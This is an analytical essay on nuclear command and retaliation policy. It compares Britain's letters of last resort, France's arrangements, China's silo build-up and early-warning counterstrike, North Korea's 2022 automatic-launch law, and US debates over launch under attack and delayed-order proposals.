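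This list is not official. In *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*, the journalist Tom Pashby reports asking the defence ministry what options it puts to prime ministers. It replied that it held no such information. The Cabinet Office gives the briefing, which makes the reply less surprising. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, is the only one to have indicated which option he favoured. He supported retaliation, reluctantly and as a last resort.

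The crew can carry out an order to retaliate without help from shore. British submarines have no permissive action links, the locks that prevent a launch until someone supplies a code, and they sail with all the information they need to attack a wide range of possible enemies. To prevent a crew from launching without authority, Britain relies instead on training and on procedures that require several people to act together.

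### What a decision made in advance gains and loses

An enemy who hoped to prevent retaliation by killing the prime minister could not be sure of succeeding, because only the prime minister knows what the letter says. A prime minister can therefore write "do not retaliate" and still deter an attack. A machine programmed not to retaliate would also deter an attack if its owner could keep the program secret, but that secret would be harder to keep because engineers would have to write and test the program.

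The enemy has to know that such letters exist, but Britain, like the Soviet Union with Perimeter, was slow to explain its arrangements. It formally acknowledged its last-resort procedure only in 2008.

Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024), a post on a defence blog, argues that the letters matter much less than people assume. This is partly right, because the hidden submarine and the nominated deputies do most to make waiting safe, and the letter matters only if the prime minister and the deputies are all dead. But without the letter, an enemy who killed them all would also have prevented the submarine from retaliating.

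The disadvantage is that the prime minister has to decide before knowing anything about the attack. The attack might be an accident, the attacker's identity might be unclear, or the survivors might already have agreed a ceasefire that a late British strike would break. Telling the captain to use his own judgement or to find an ally gives the decision to someone who may know more, though how much more depends on what the crew can hear. It also means an unelected officer or a foreign government may decide whether to kill millions of people.

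Letters can become more out of date on longer patrols because the navy cannot replace them while a boat is at sea. In 1997, Tony Blair was annoyed that one submarine was still carrying John Major's letter. *Vengeance* sailed on 12 April 2026, when Keir Starmer was prime minister. Burnham had replaced him by 30 July, and the boat returned on 15 November, so it must have carried Starmer's letter for at least three and a half months after he left office. Burnham could still have sent orders by radio, but if he and his deputies had been killed, the captain would have followed Starmer's instructions.

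### Relying on one boat

If an enemy sank the submarine on patrol, Britain might have nothing left to retaliate with, and fear of this could bring back the pressure to fire early. Suppose a prime minister considers losing the ability to retaliate as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. By the rule used for launch on warning, if the chance of losing the boat while waiting is 1 per cent, the prime minister should be 99 per cent sure of an attack before launching. If the chance is 50 per cent, the threshold falls to 67 per cent. A second boat at sea, facing the same danger independently, would raise the threshold to 80 per cent.

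There is no public evidence that anyone can follow a British submarine throughout a patrol, and the navy uses its attack submarines to protect the missile boats. Long patrols may make the missile boats easier to detect, though. *Vengeance* came home covered in algae and missing many of the rubber tiles that absorb sonar and muffle its own noise. Altman and Newdick consider missing tiles typical after a long deployment, and Tom Shugart, a retired American submariner, took the boat's appearance as a sign of a job well done. Even so, losing tiles can only make a boat easier to detect.

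The reliability of the missiles is a smaller worry. British test launches failed in June 2016 and January 2024, and the second missile fell into the sea near HMS *Vanguard*. The defence ministry blamed circumstances specific to the 2024 test and cited more than 190 successful Trident launches, nearly all American. Even if each missile had only a 50% chance of working, the chance of all eight on a submarine failing would be 1 in 256 (0.5⁸), provided the failures were independent. A fault common to the whole stock, or one in the submarine's launch equipment, would be far more serious. Public failures may also make an enemy doubt the force more than the record justifies.

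Britain plans to buy at least 12 F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission. They would carry American bombs under American control, so they could not replace a lost submarine if Britain had to act alone.

### How France does it

France also has four missile submarines and has kept at least one at sea since 1972. Its patrols usually last about ten weeks, which suggests Britain's seven-month patrols are due to maintenance problems, not the size of the fleet. France has a second kind of nuclear weapon, a cruise missile carried by aircraft.

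Only the French president can order a nuclear strike. If the president dies, the constitution temporarily passes most presidential powers to the president of the Senate, or to the government if the Senate's president cannot serve. An enemy can look up the first successor's name, whereas Britain's prime minister chooses the country's nuclear deputies and need not make their names public. France has never disclosed an equivalent of the letters, and it keeps secret the details of how it would retaliate after an attack that killed its leaders. In 2025 the two countries declared that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated. Coordinated patrols might reduce the danger of relying on one submarine, though neither country has promised to retaliate on the other's behalf if the other's government is destroyed.

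### Could other states copy it?

Britain has advantages that few nuclear-armed states share. Its submarines are quiet, can reach deep ocean soon after leaving port, and carry missiles that can hit almost any likely enemy from there. Pakistan has tested a submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of only about 450 kilometres, so a submarine carrying it would have to approach the enemy's coast. Pakistan's submarines are also diesel-electric and have to come near the surface for air to recharge their batteries. These limits would make waiting for weeks much more dangerous for a Pakistani crew than for a British one.

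Britain also requires little of its force, which is meant to inflict terrible damage in retaliation, not to destroy enemy missiles before launch. As a NATO member, Britain is also protected by American nuclear forces, so a gap in its patrols is less frightening than it would be for a country without allies. A state on its own would probably want two boats always at sea, which by the arithmetic above requires a much larger fleet.

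A country that copies Britain's letters must also let the people who receive them launch without a code, and leave them out of contact for long periods with nobody to stop them. A ruler who fears a coup may not accept that. Even the United States, whose submarines carry the same missile, has required its crews to obtain a code from outside since the late 1990s. This protects against a disobedient crew, but it gives an enemy a reason again to kill everyone who could send the code. Britain can do without the code because its governments trust naval officers not to start a war on their own.

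## China and North Korea: arsenals that fear a disarming strike

Chinese leaders give their officers much less freedom than British captains have. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, controls China's nuclear warheads, and the armed forces store nearly all of them apart from their missiles. China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it kept a small force and planned to absorb an attack, then retaliate with whatever survived. It is now building a larger force that may be able to launch before an attack arrives. North Korea has far fewer weapons than China and has written immediate retaliation into law.

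### A small force that could wait

As recently as 2020, the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s of warheads. China protected this force mainly by making it hard to find. It kept launchers in tunnels scattered through mountain ranges, moved missiles by road and never disclosed how many weapons it had. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher, so China could always retaliate with whatever survived.

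Secrecy about numbers was useful too. In 1984 American defence intelligence thought China had between 150 and 360 warheads. An attacker who had destroyed 150 could not have known whether none remained or 210. But secrecy also encouraged exaggeration. The same study projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, several times as many as it actually had 25 years later.

The warheads were in storage, so a false alarm could not lead straight to a launch. Analysts describe six stages of alert. In the first four, missile bases go from everyday readiness to full readiness, and designated commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives. A preparatory order then sends mobile launchers to their sites, and a final order authorises the launch. Before a nuclear strike, special units would also have to bring the warheads by road or rail and fit them to the missiles.

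Storing warheads apart from missiles made China's forces slower to launch. A surprise attack could bury the warheads in the central store under the Qinling mountains, or cut the roads between regional depots and the launchers. Moving warheads during a crisis might also look like preparation for a first strike. Kristensen and colleagues think the delay is tolerable because a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of tension or a conventional war, which would leave time to arm the missiles. In April 2026 the Chinese government still described its forces this way, telling a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they keep a "moderate level of alert", raise it under nuclear threat, and strike back if the country "suffers a nuclear attack".

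### Silos, satellites and submarines

The force itself has changed a great deal.

| | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Low 200s (2020) | About 620 |
| Silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles | None, apart from training silos | 320 built or under construction |
| Silos for older, liquid-fuel missiles | 18 | 48 when construction ends |
| Launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads | 18 (2018) | About 300 |

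The 2026 figures are from Kristensen and colleagues. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) gives a similar stockpile, in the low 600s through 2024, and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The two estimates are not fully independent. Kristensen and colleagues can get above 600 from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of those silos, but a search of commercial satellite images found no widespread loading.

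The Pentagon's 2025 report also omits an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. The omission does not necessarily mean that officials have abandoned the projection. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the new format focuses on recent information and no longer repeats older assessments.

The solid-fuel silos are about three kilometres apart, in three desert fields beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. If each silo holds one missile with one warhead, they are poor targets by the standard the Scowcroft Commission used. An attacker assigning two warheads to each of the 320 silos would use 640 warheads to destroy at most 320. If only about 100 silos are loaded and the attacker cannot tell which, it would use more than six warheads for every missile destroyed. This is close to the reasoning behind the MX shelters,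 though no public evidence shows that Chinese planners intended it.

China's six missile submarines give it much less time to decide on a response than Britain's four give Britain. American officials have described their patrols since 2021 as "near-continuous", but on 8 March 2026 satellite images showed all six in port. The boats are noisy, so in a war China would probably keep them in protected waters close to home. From the South China Sea their missiles cannot reach the continental United States, and from the Bohai Sea, east of Beijing, they can reach only its north-west. American officials have said privately that boats on patrol carry warheads, but nobody has confirmed it. China is building more submarines of this type and planning a quieter class.

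### Early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon thinks China wants an option similar to launch on warning for its silo-based missiles, which it calls an "early warning counterstrike", from the Chinese term. The Pentagon says China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack. In December 2024 Chinese crews launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a real counterstrike would require.

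If an American land-based missile takes half an hour to arrive, an alert four minutes after launch leaves 26 minutes before impact. A submarine missile with a flight time of 15 minutes would leave 11. Radar confirmation, the leaders' decision and the retaliatory launch would have to fit into that time.

There is more evidence that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning than that it has decided to rely on it. The Pentagon says only that China probably made progress toward this ability in 2024. Kristensen and colleagues point out that silos and warning satellites would also help China disperse its forces or launch quickly in a crisis without firing on warning. In an exercise in November 2021, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from the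 Chinese account whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

A prompt nuclear launch also requires missiles that already have warheads. Xi Jinping has dismissed many senior officers of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, and American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. Kristensen and colleagues think the purge makes Xi unlikely to hand warheads over to the military under normal circumstances. Distrust of officers could push an autocrat towards automation, but in China it may be slowing any launch by keeping warheads off the missiles.

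China's protection against false alarms may be weak. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) find that Chinese researchers are less interested in separate confirmation by satellite and radar, as in the American system, than in quickly combining data from many sensors into one assessment, often with machine learning. This can correct for noise in a single sensor, but it can also hide conflicts between radar and satellite data.

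In the earlier example of an American satellite and radar, a confirmed warning was about 99 per cent likely to be true. If combining the data let through one false report in 100, instead of one in 10,000, that likelihood would fall to 50 per cent.

Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack. In 2025 China's National Defense University praised a Rocket Force researcher for removing security measures that slowed down command. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot be highly confident, since secret procedures may be stricter than the published research suggests. They consider automated retaliation unlikely. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons to avoid it, and Xi has since affirmed human control.

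### Why China changed course

A small arsenal is at risk from missile defence as well as from a first strike. If an attack destroys nine-tenths of 200 warheads, a defence that can stop 20 will stop all the survivors. If the same share of 620 warheads is destroyed, 62 survive and 42 get through. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) says that China is improving its early warning, rapid response, survivability and ability to get missiles through defences. It also condemns Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. China started building its new silos in 2020, about five years before the United States announced Golden Dome, so Golden Dome cannot have prompted them. But the Chinese government's complaints about missile defence go back to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which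 took effect in 2002.

Nothing China is known to be building would bring it close to parity with the United States, though some American officials believe parity is its aim. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the present American stockpile. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, rightly objects that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging how fast the Chinese arsenal is growing, but the errors have gone in both directions, as the 1984 projection shows.

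China could have ambitions well short of parity. Erickson (2025) recounts in *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* that in December 2012, nineteen days after taking power, Xi called the missile force a "pillar of our status as a great power" and told its generals to plan for intervention by a powerful enemy. Chinese military writers use the term "strategic counterbalance" for offsetting a stronger opponent's advantages. In a war over Taiwan, that would mean using nuclear weapons to deter the United States from intervening.

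The armed forces and their suppliers have also gained from the expansion. Xi made the missile force a full service at the end of 2015, and factories and other sites connected with it have grown by about 21 million square feet since 2020. Its commanders had good reason to want more missiles, and the corruption suggests that some people made money from them. But construction continued after Xi removed those commanders, so they were probably not the main cause of the expansion.

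Fear of a disarming strike explains China's silos, warning satellites and interest in penetrating missile defences better than prestige does. It explains the DF-26 less well, since that missile cannot reach the continental United States. The Pentagon also thinks the DF-26 would suit a low-yield warhead, which would be more useful for limited strikes in a regional war than for retaliation against a superpower. Xi may have wanted both a retaliatory force and one for limited regional strikes, but his government has released very little that would help outsiders decide between these explanations.

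### Launch on warning and no first use

A Chinese official could argue that launching on warning keeps the promise of no first use because the enemy's missiles would already be in flight. The government's wording allows this reading, since China might "suffer" an attack either when the warheads explode or when the enemy launches them. The commitment in the 2025 white paper to "striking only after being attacked" is just as ambiguous.

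The argument works only if the warning is correct. If China launched on a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing that it had kept its promise. It could also break the promise by responding to a real but conventional attack, because a satellite can detect a rocket but not whether its warhead is nuclear. Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional ones, so some of them seem to have considered exceptions already.

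China could reduce this conflict by copying the Soviet Union's "launch from under attack", in which leaders would wait for a nuclear explosion before firing the missiles that had not yet been hit. China would lose some silos in the first wave, and the plan would work only if its leaders and their communications survived the same explosions.

Putting warheads on the missiles would weaken the promise even if China never launched on warning. Storing them separately gave the promise some physical support, because a missile without a warhead cannot carry out a surprise nuclear attack, whether or not foreign governments trust China's statements. Outsiders could never fully verify the storage, however.

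### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea has more reason than China to fear a disarming strike. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) puts the North's arsenal at about 60 to 100 weapons, with enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. South Korean missiles could reach Pyongyang within minutes, and South Korea has a plan, called Kill Chain, to strike the North's missiles if it detects preparations to fire them. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* reports that Kim Jong Un cited Kill Chain as a sign of a worsening situation when North Korea adopted a new nuclear law in September 2022.

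North Korea's nuclear law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons. It also provides that if an attack by hostile forces places the nuclear command system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* treats this as a signal that North Korea would respond to a decapitation strike with nuclear weapons. Panda (2022), in *North Korea’s New Nuclear Law Drives Nail in the Coffin of Denuclearization*, thinks the law widened the circumstances in which North Korea might use nuclear weapons but did not overturn its strategy.

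This is a much looser condition than Perimeter's, which included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. Under the North Korean law, the command system only has to be in danger, and the attack does not have to be nuclear. A conventional missile that hit a headquarters might be enough, even if Kim was elsewhere and unharmed.

"Automatically" is more likely to mean that officers would follow prepared orders if they lost contact with Kim than that a machine would send the order. There is no public evidence that North Korea has the network of sensors and transmitters a machine would need. Ellen Kim (2022), in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, describes the provision as automation "at lower levels of authority" and thinks it could make a crisis less stable. The clause could also be largely a bluff, since American and South Korean planners have to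 take it seriously whether or not any officer has such orders.

Delegating the launch decision would expose Kim to the same risk of disobedience as copying Britain's letters. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) discusses how he must balance a useful nuclear force against his highly personal rule. He could keep full control in peacetime and hand out launch authority only in a crisis, but officers would then receive it when they were most likely to mistake a broken radio link for an attack.

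North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the text that November. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reports that the changes strengthen Kim's authority over the nuclear forces, and Han says they write command procedures into the constitution. Kim evidently wants more formal control over a force that is supposed to act without him if necessary.

The clause might still make Kim more patient, as Perimeter's builders claimed their system did for Soviet leaders. But his officers are supposed to act "immediately", so they would lose any time that Kim gained.

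### Missiles on the road and at sea

North Korea's mobile missiles should reduce the need for this speed if some of them can stay hidden. Since 2023 it has tested solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which do not need fuelling before launch, so a launcher can spend less time in the open. A larger arsenal would also help. If 5 per cent of 80 weapons survived an attack, North Korea would have four left. At the production rate Han gives, it could have roughly 120 to 260 weapons by 2035, and the same survival rate would leave it with 6 to 13.

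But North Korea's leaders and communications may be easier to destroy than its missiles. The automatic clause directly addresses that problem, which more launchers would not solve.

North Korea's short-range missiles give it a different reason to be able to strike quickly. Its forces rehearse nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, and Han believes the arsenal now serves to coerce and to fight a war as well as to protect the regime. Such weapons are most useful early, before enemy aircraft have left their bases, so Kim would have some reason to want a fast force even if he were confident that part of it would survive a first strike.

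Submarines could in principle give Kim weeks to decide, as they give a British prime minister. In 2023 North Korea launched a missile submarine based on an old Soviet diesel-electric design, and in 2025 state media showed a nuclear-powered one under construction. The diesel-electric boat would have to come up for air, like Pakistan's, and get past the South Korean, Japanese and American navies to reach open ocean. Kim would also have to trust its captain more than he seems to trust anyone, or require a launch code from shore.

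### Do insecure forces push states towards speed?

North Korea fits Horowitz's hypothesis that states unsure of their ability to retaliate are more willing to accept risky automation, but it does not strongly support it. Because Kim rules personally, he would fear decapitation however many missiles survived, and his plans for fighting a war would favour speed anyway. It is also uncertain how much automation, if any, North Korea uses to carry out the law.

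China is a harder test of the idea that insecurity leads a state to prepare for faster launch. It was slowest to respond when its arsenal was smallest. It began building the means to launch on warning while it was also adding silos, mobile launchers and warheads, which made retaliation more certain. If insecurity led directly to speed, China should have been fastest to respond when its arsenal was smallest and slower as its forces became more survivable.

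One reply is that the hypothesis is about leaders' confidence, not the number of weapons. Earlier Chinese leaders may have felt safe with a few surviving weapons, while Xi may feel less safe with an arsenal of 620 because American missile defences and conventional weapons have improved. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis very difficult to test, since nobody outside Beijing can measure his confidence.

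China's early nuclear force could only ride out an attack, because it lacked warning satellites, suitable radars and missiles that could launch quickly. China has since built 320 silos at fixed points that satellites can photograph. Because these silos are vulnerable even when the rest of the force is safe, they gave China a reason to want launch on warning that it did not have when it relied on tunnels and trucks. The United States gave itself a similar reason when it kept Minuteman and MX missiles in silos after its submarines were at sea.

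Chinese strategists may not see speed and survivability as alternatives. The government's 2015 defence white paper listed rapid response among the ways to make its nuclear forces more survivable. A missile launched before an incoming warhead hits its silo has survived in a sense, but launching it that early gives leaders no extra time to think.

A larger and better protected force makes waiting less dangerous, so under the rule for launching on warning, Chinese leaders should demand stronger evidence before they fire. But the new force also removes a physical obstacle that, under the old arrangements, would have kept them from launching on a false alarm, however convincing it looked. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal might make the leadership less worried about survival and less likely to overreact, which is plausible as long as the warning system does not mislead it.

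The hypothesis fits China's approach to automation better than its approach to speed in general. China has shown little sign of wanting machines to order retaliation, as one would expect if it were becoming more confident that its forces would survive a first strike. Its researchers are more willing to rely on AI to judge whether an attack is under way than to let it order a response.

It would be most useful to know whether China keeps warheads on its silo-based missiles in peacetime. China has been tunnelling next to the Yumen silo field since early 2025, and the Hami field already has two underground complexes. Kristensen and colleagues think these may be for storing warheads. If so, crews could arm the missiles much faster than before, but they would still need an order to do so.

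## The United States today: launch under attack, or decide later

Unlike China, the United States keeps a nuclear warhead on each of its 400 land-based missiles at all times, and crews can fire them within minutes of an order. Its official policy does not depend on that speed. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the ability to launch under attack but held that American forces could withstand a first strike and still respond. In June 2013, Barack Obama had already told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning while keeping the ability to do it.

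*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Biden issued new planning guidance in March 2024 requiring the United States to be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. This gives planners a reason to care how much of the US nuclear force would survive an attack by one of them. In February 2026 it was still unclear whether the Trump administration would conduct its own posture review.

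Three former heads of Strategic Command have argued for dropping launch under attack. Defenders of the option doubt that American forces are as safe as official policy implies, or think the option helps prevent an attack even if the forces are that safe.

### What would be left after a large attack

Multiplying the launchers in each part of the force by the warheads on each launcher and by the share that survives gives a rough estimate of the surviving warheads. Kristensen and colleagues supply the numbers of launchers and warheads. For the silos, War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* reports computer simulations by Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT. In the largest attack they simulated, Russia aims all its deployed ballistic missiles at the 400 silos, with a total of 1,386 warheads, or three or four for each silo. Montoya and Kemp assumed that every warhead worked and that no explosion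 disturbed the warheads arriving after it. On average, 102 American missiles survived.

Suppose Russia attacks by surprise. Eight of the 14 American missile submarines are at sea (the usual number is eight to ten), and Russia cannot find them. It destroys every submarine in port and every bomber, because bombers have not been on nuclear alert since 1991.

| | Launchers | Warheads on each | Share surviving | Warheads left |
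|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 400 | 1 | 26% | 102 |
| Missiles on eight submarines at sea | 160 | 4.5 | 100% | 720 |
| Bombers | 60 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | | | 822 |

If the president had fired all the silo missiles in time, the total would have been 1,120. The estimate is pessimistic for the United States because if Russia used every ballistic missile on silos, it would have none left for the submarine and bomber bases. But it also optimistically assumes that someone is alive to give the order and that the submarines receive it.

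The result depends mostly on the submarines.

| Submarines surviving at sea | Warheads left after riding out the attack | Warheads available if all silo missiles launch in time | Share lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 400 | 75% |
| 4 | 462 | 760 | 39% |
| 8 | 822 | 1,120 | 27% |
| 10 | 1,002 | 1,300 | 23% |

Waiting leaves 298 fewer warheads in every row, slightly more than three submarines carry. Sending four more submarines to sea in a crisis would protect about 360. The Congressional Research Service estimates that 12 operational submarines carry about 1,000 warheads, or 83 each. Using that figure instead of the 90 assumed here changes little. With a few days' notice, the Air Force might also save 150 of the 300 weapons at its bomber bases.

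When Montoya and Kemp simulated an attack with one warhead aimed at each silo, 205 missiles survived. In their all-out attack, 102 survived. If every later warhead were as effective as the first, only about 42 would be left. The simulated figure is higher presumably because Russia would have to use less suitable weapons for the later shots. But the silo simulation matters less, because eight submarines would still carry 720 warheads even if no silo survived. Launching early would be decisive only if Russia could find most of the submarines, and there is no public evidence that it can.

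The number of warheads on each silo missile may also change. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) cites a trade-press report that the Air Force tested a Minuteman with two warheads on 3 March, and treats this as a step towards deploying more than one on each missile. The Air Force has occasionally run such tests for years to show that it could do this, so the test alone is weak evidence that it will. If all 400 missiles carried two warheads, waiting would mean losing 596 warheads instead of 298, and each silo would be a more tempting target. Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its own missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

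### What the surviving warheads could do

Montoya and Kemp also compare the surviving missiles with the targets they would have to hit. They count 126 Russian silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. Assigning two warheads to each silo and four to each base would use 300 of the 400 American silo missiles, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, there would be no point in hitting the empty silos and bases, and the United States would have 102 missiles for the other targets. By their count, waiting would therefore leave about as many missiles for those targets as launching under attack.

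This works only if Russia fires everything. A Russian planner who used one warhead on each American silo would keep hundreds in reserve, and the United States would have 205 silo missiles for a list of targets that might still need more. It would have to use submarine missiles against some of the Russian silos, which it could do now because the current Trident missile, unlike Polaris, can destroy hardened targets. Losing silo missiles therefore matters much less than it did during the MX debate.

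### The case for prompt launch

Adam Lowther, who had earlier argued for an American dead hand, and Derek Williams, an Air Force officer, replied to Montoya and Kemp in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They think the option is meant to deter Russia from attacking at all, and that counting surviving weapons misses this purpose. Russia must commit a large part of its force at once because the silos may be empty by the time its warheads arrive. If Russia knew the missiles would stay in their silos, it could fire one round, use satellites to see which silos it had missed, and fire again at those.

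This is a good argument against disabling the missiles, but a weaker one against waiting. A president who waited for the first explosions could fire the surviving missiles while Russian officers were still studying their satellite images. A Russian planner also couldn't be sure that the president would wait. Lowther and Williams reply that the only way to demonstrate a commitment to wait is to take the missiles off alert. But a president who wants to avoid acting on a false alarm doesn't need to demonstrate anything to Russia. Chambers and colleagues raise the better objection that a private decision to wait might leak.

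They also point out that silo missiles force an attacker to strike hundreds of targets spread over several thousand square miles. Without them, an attacker might destroy the whole strategic force by hitting a small number of targets. This is a reason to own silo missiles but not to fire them early, since they would absorb just as many Russian warheads if the president planned to wait.

Some targets may not stay in place for long. Chambers and colleagues give the example of intelligence that North Korea is about to move its nuclear launchers out of their garrisons. They accept that the United States could not disarm Russia or China, though a president whose country had already suffered millions of casualties might want to destroy as much of their forces as he could. Both cases are reasons to be able to strike soon after a decision, and submarine missiles are fast enough for that. Neither requires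 a president to act on an unconfirmed warning. A visible ability to destroy North Korea's launchers on short notice also gives Kim Jong Un more reason to use them early.

The defenders' most serious argument is that an attack could leave a president unable to command the nuclear forces. Some of the best evidence for this comes from opponents of prompt launch. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018), a study from Princeton University and the disarmament group Global Zero, concluded that a few weapons aimed at key points could be enough. Russian submarines have patrolled near the East Coast, and cruise missiles fired from there could destroy Washington with little warning. A president would have about ten minutes to leave the White House and could not easily join a secure conference on the way to a helicopter. In exercises and real emergencies, officials had often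 failed to connect the president with the defense secretary and other advisers in time.

Let q be the chance that a retaliation order gets through after the attack. The expected number of usable warheads is then 822 × q. If q is 0.64, unreliable communications reduce that number by 296, about the same as losing the silos. If q is 0.5, they reduce it by 411. In a real attack, nearly all of the warheads might be usable or almost none, and that prospect would frighten a president more than an average loss.

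A president who expects the command system to fail therefore has a better reason to fire at once than one worried only about silos. But prompt launch depends on that same command system and on warning sensors. Chambers and colleagues expect that a large Russian strike would come during a war in which Russia had already damaged some of those sensors. Existing radars and satellites are also poorly suited to tracking cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons. If such weapons killed the president, there might have been no warning to prompt a launch.

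### A delayed order

In 2019 James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a way to protect retaliation without firing at once. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, calls it "decide under attack". It would work like this:

1. Sensors report an attack, but the president is not certain that it is real.
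2. The president orders a response that will begin a few hours later. It would use submarine missiles, bombers that took off immediately and any silo missiles that survived.
3. If the attack turns out to be false, the president cancels the order.
4. If the attack is real and the president survives, he or she can change the response to suit what has happened.
5. If the attack is real and the president is dead, the response goes ahead.

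A president who was certain of the attack could still launch immediately. Winnefeld would tell other countries about the delayed option, because it could not deter them if they did not know about it.

He compares it with the four ways a warning could end today. If the attack is real and the president launches, the United States retaliates. If the warning is false and the president holds back, the result is a close call. The other two outcomes are disasters. A president may doubt a real warning, hold back and be killed before anyone can respond. With a delayed order, the response would still go ahead. Or a president may believe a false warning and launch missiles that nobody can recall. A delayed order would leave time to notice that nothing had exploded.

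Winnefeld's belief that his option would improve the outcome in all four cases is too strong. If the attack is real and the president would have launched anyway, delay could mean losing about 300 warheads, though it would also leave time to choose a better response. If the warning is false and the president would have done nothing, the option could make things worse. An order that can be cancelled is easier to give, so some presidents would give one on weaker evidence, and somebody would then have to cancel it.

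He concedes the risk that a false warning might lead the president to give the order, and then either the entire command system might fail in peacetime or the president might be incapacitated with no successor available. He considers the odds minuscule, and these events are very unlikely to coincide by chance. Eight presidents have died in office since 1789, about one every thirty years, so the chance of a death in any particular four-hour period is roughly one in 65,000. Even then, a successor would usually be available.

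But the failures might have a common cause. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, want to replace launch under attack with decide under attack. They admit that an enemy could feed a convincing false signal into several warning systems and then cut the president's communications. They reply that the delay would help, as would other means of communication, which would still be intact because no real attack had happened. That is reassuring in peacetime, but less so in a conventional war, when an enemy might already be attacking satellites and command posts that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

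The risks would depend on who held the order, which Winnefeld leaves open. If every submarine crew held it and fired at the set time unless told otherwise, a cancellation would have to reach every crew. Suppose each of eight boats had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing it. The chance that at least one would fire is then about 0.8 per cent, and each boat carries about 90 warheads. A command aircraft could instead hold the order and transmit it only when the time was up. The cancellation would then have to reach only the aircraft, but retaliation would depend on the aircraft surviving.

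Winnefeld says his proposal differs from Russia's Dead Hand because the president would make the decision. His proposal is closer to the Soviet preliminary command, which also launched nothing by itself. He could reduce the risk he concedes by requiring signs of nuclear explosions before a launch, as the Soviet system did.

### A force that could only retaliate

Blair and colleagues would go much further and give up the weapons and plans that make speed valuable. They want the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, stop aiming at enemy nuclear forces and end its reliance on prompt launch. It would instead target government facilities, transport and banking networks, oil refineries, power stations and similar sites. These can't move or fire back, so it makes little difference whether a warhead arrives in half an hour or a week later.

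They calculate that such a plan would need to cover 445 points and that conventional weapons and cyberattacks could deal with 30 per cent of them, leaving about 312 for nuclear weapons. Five new submarines would carry 128 warheads each, or 640 in total. Three submarines would normally be at sea, with 384 warheads. Forty bombers would stay in reserve, off alert and with their weapons in storage, in case of problems with the submarines. The United States would retire all its silo missiles.

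This would leave no land-based weapons that a president had to use or lose, but it would also leave very little margin at sea. If an enemy sank one of the three submarines, the other two would have 256 warheads, fewer than the 312 points in the plan, whereas losing one of today's eight would leave about 630. Blair and colleagues would put some bombers on alert if a threat to the submarines appeared, or even if analysts thought a breakthrough might go unnoticed.

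The small margin may not matter much for deterring an attack on the United States, since even 128 warheads could wreck any country. It matters more for allies that rely on American protection. Chambers and colleagues argue that doubts about American capabilities could lead some allies to seek other protection, which might include their own nuclear weapons.

As a first step, Blair and colleagues would take the existing missiles off alert, so that preparing a launch would take 24 to 72 hours. For example, maintenance crews would enter each silo and switch off its launch circuits, and submarine crews would no longer have to be ready to fire in minutes. This would also protect against faults in the missiles themselves. On 10 January 1984, a computer glitch falsely signalled that a Minuteman was about to launch itself, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later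 denied there had been any real danger.

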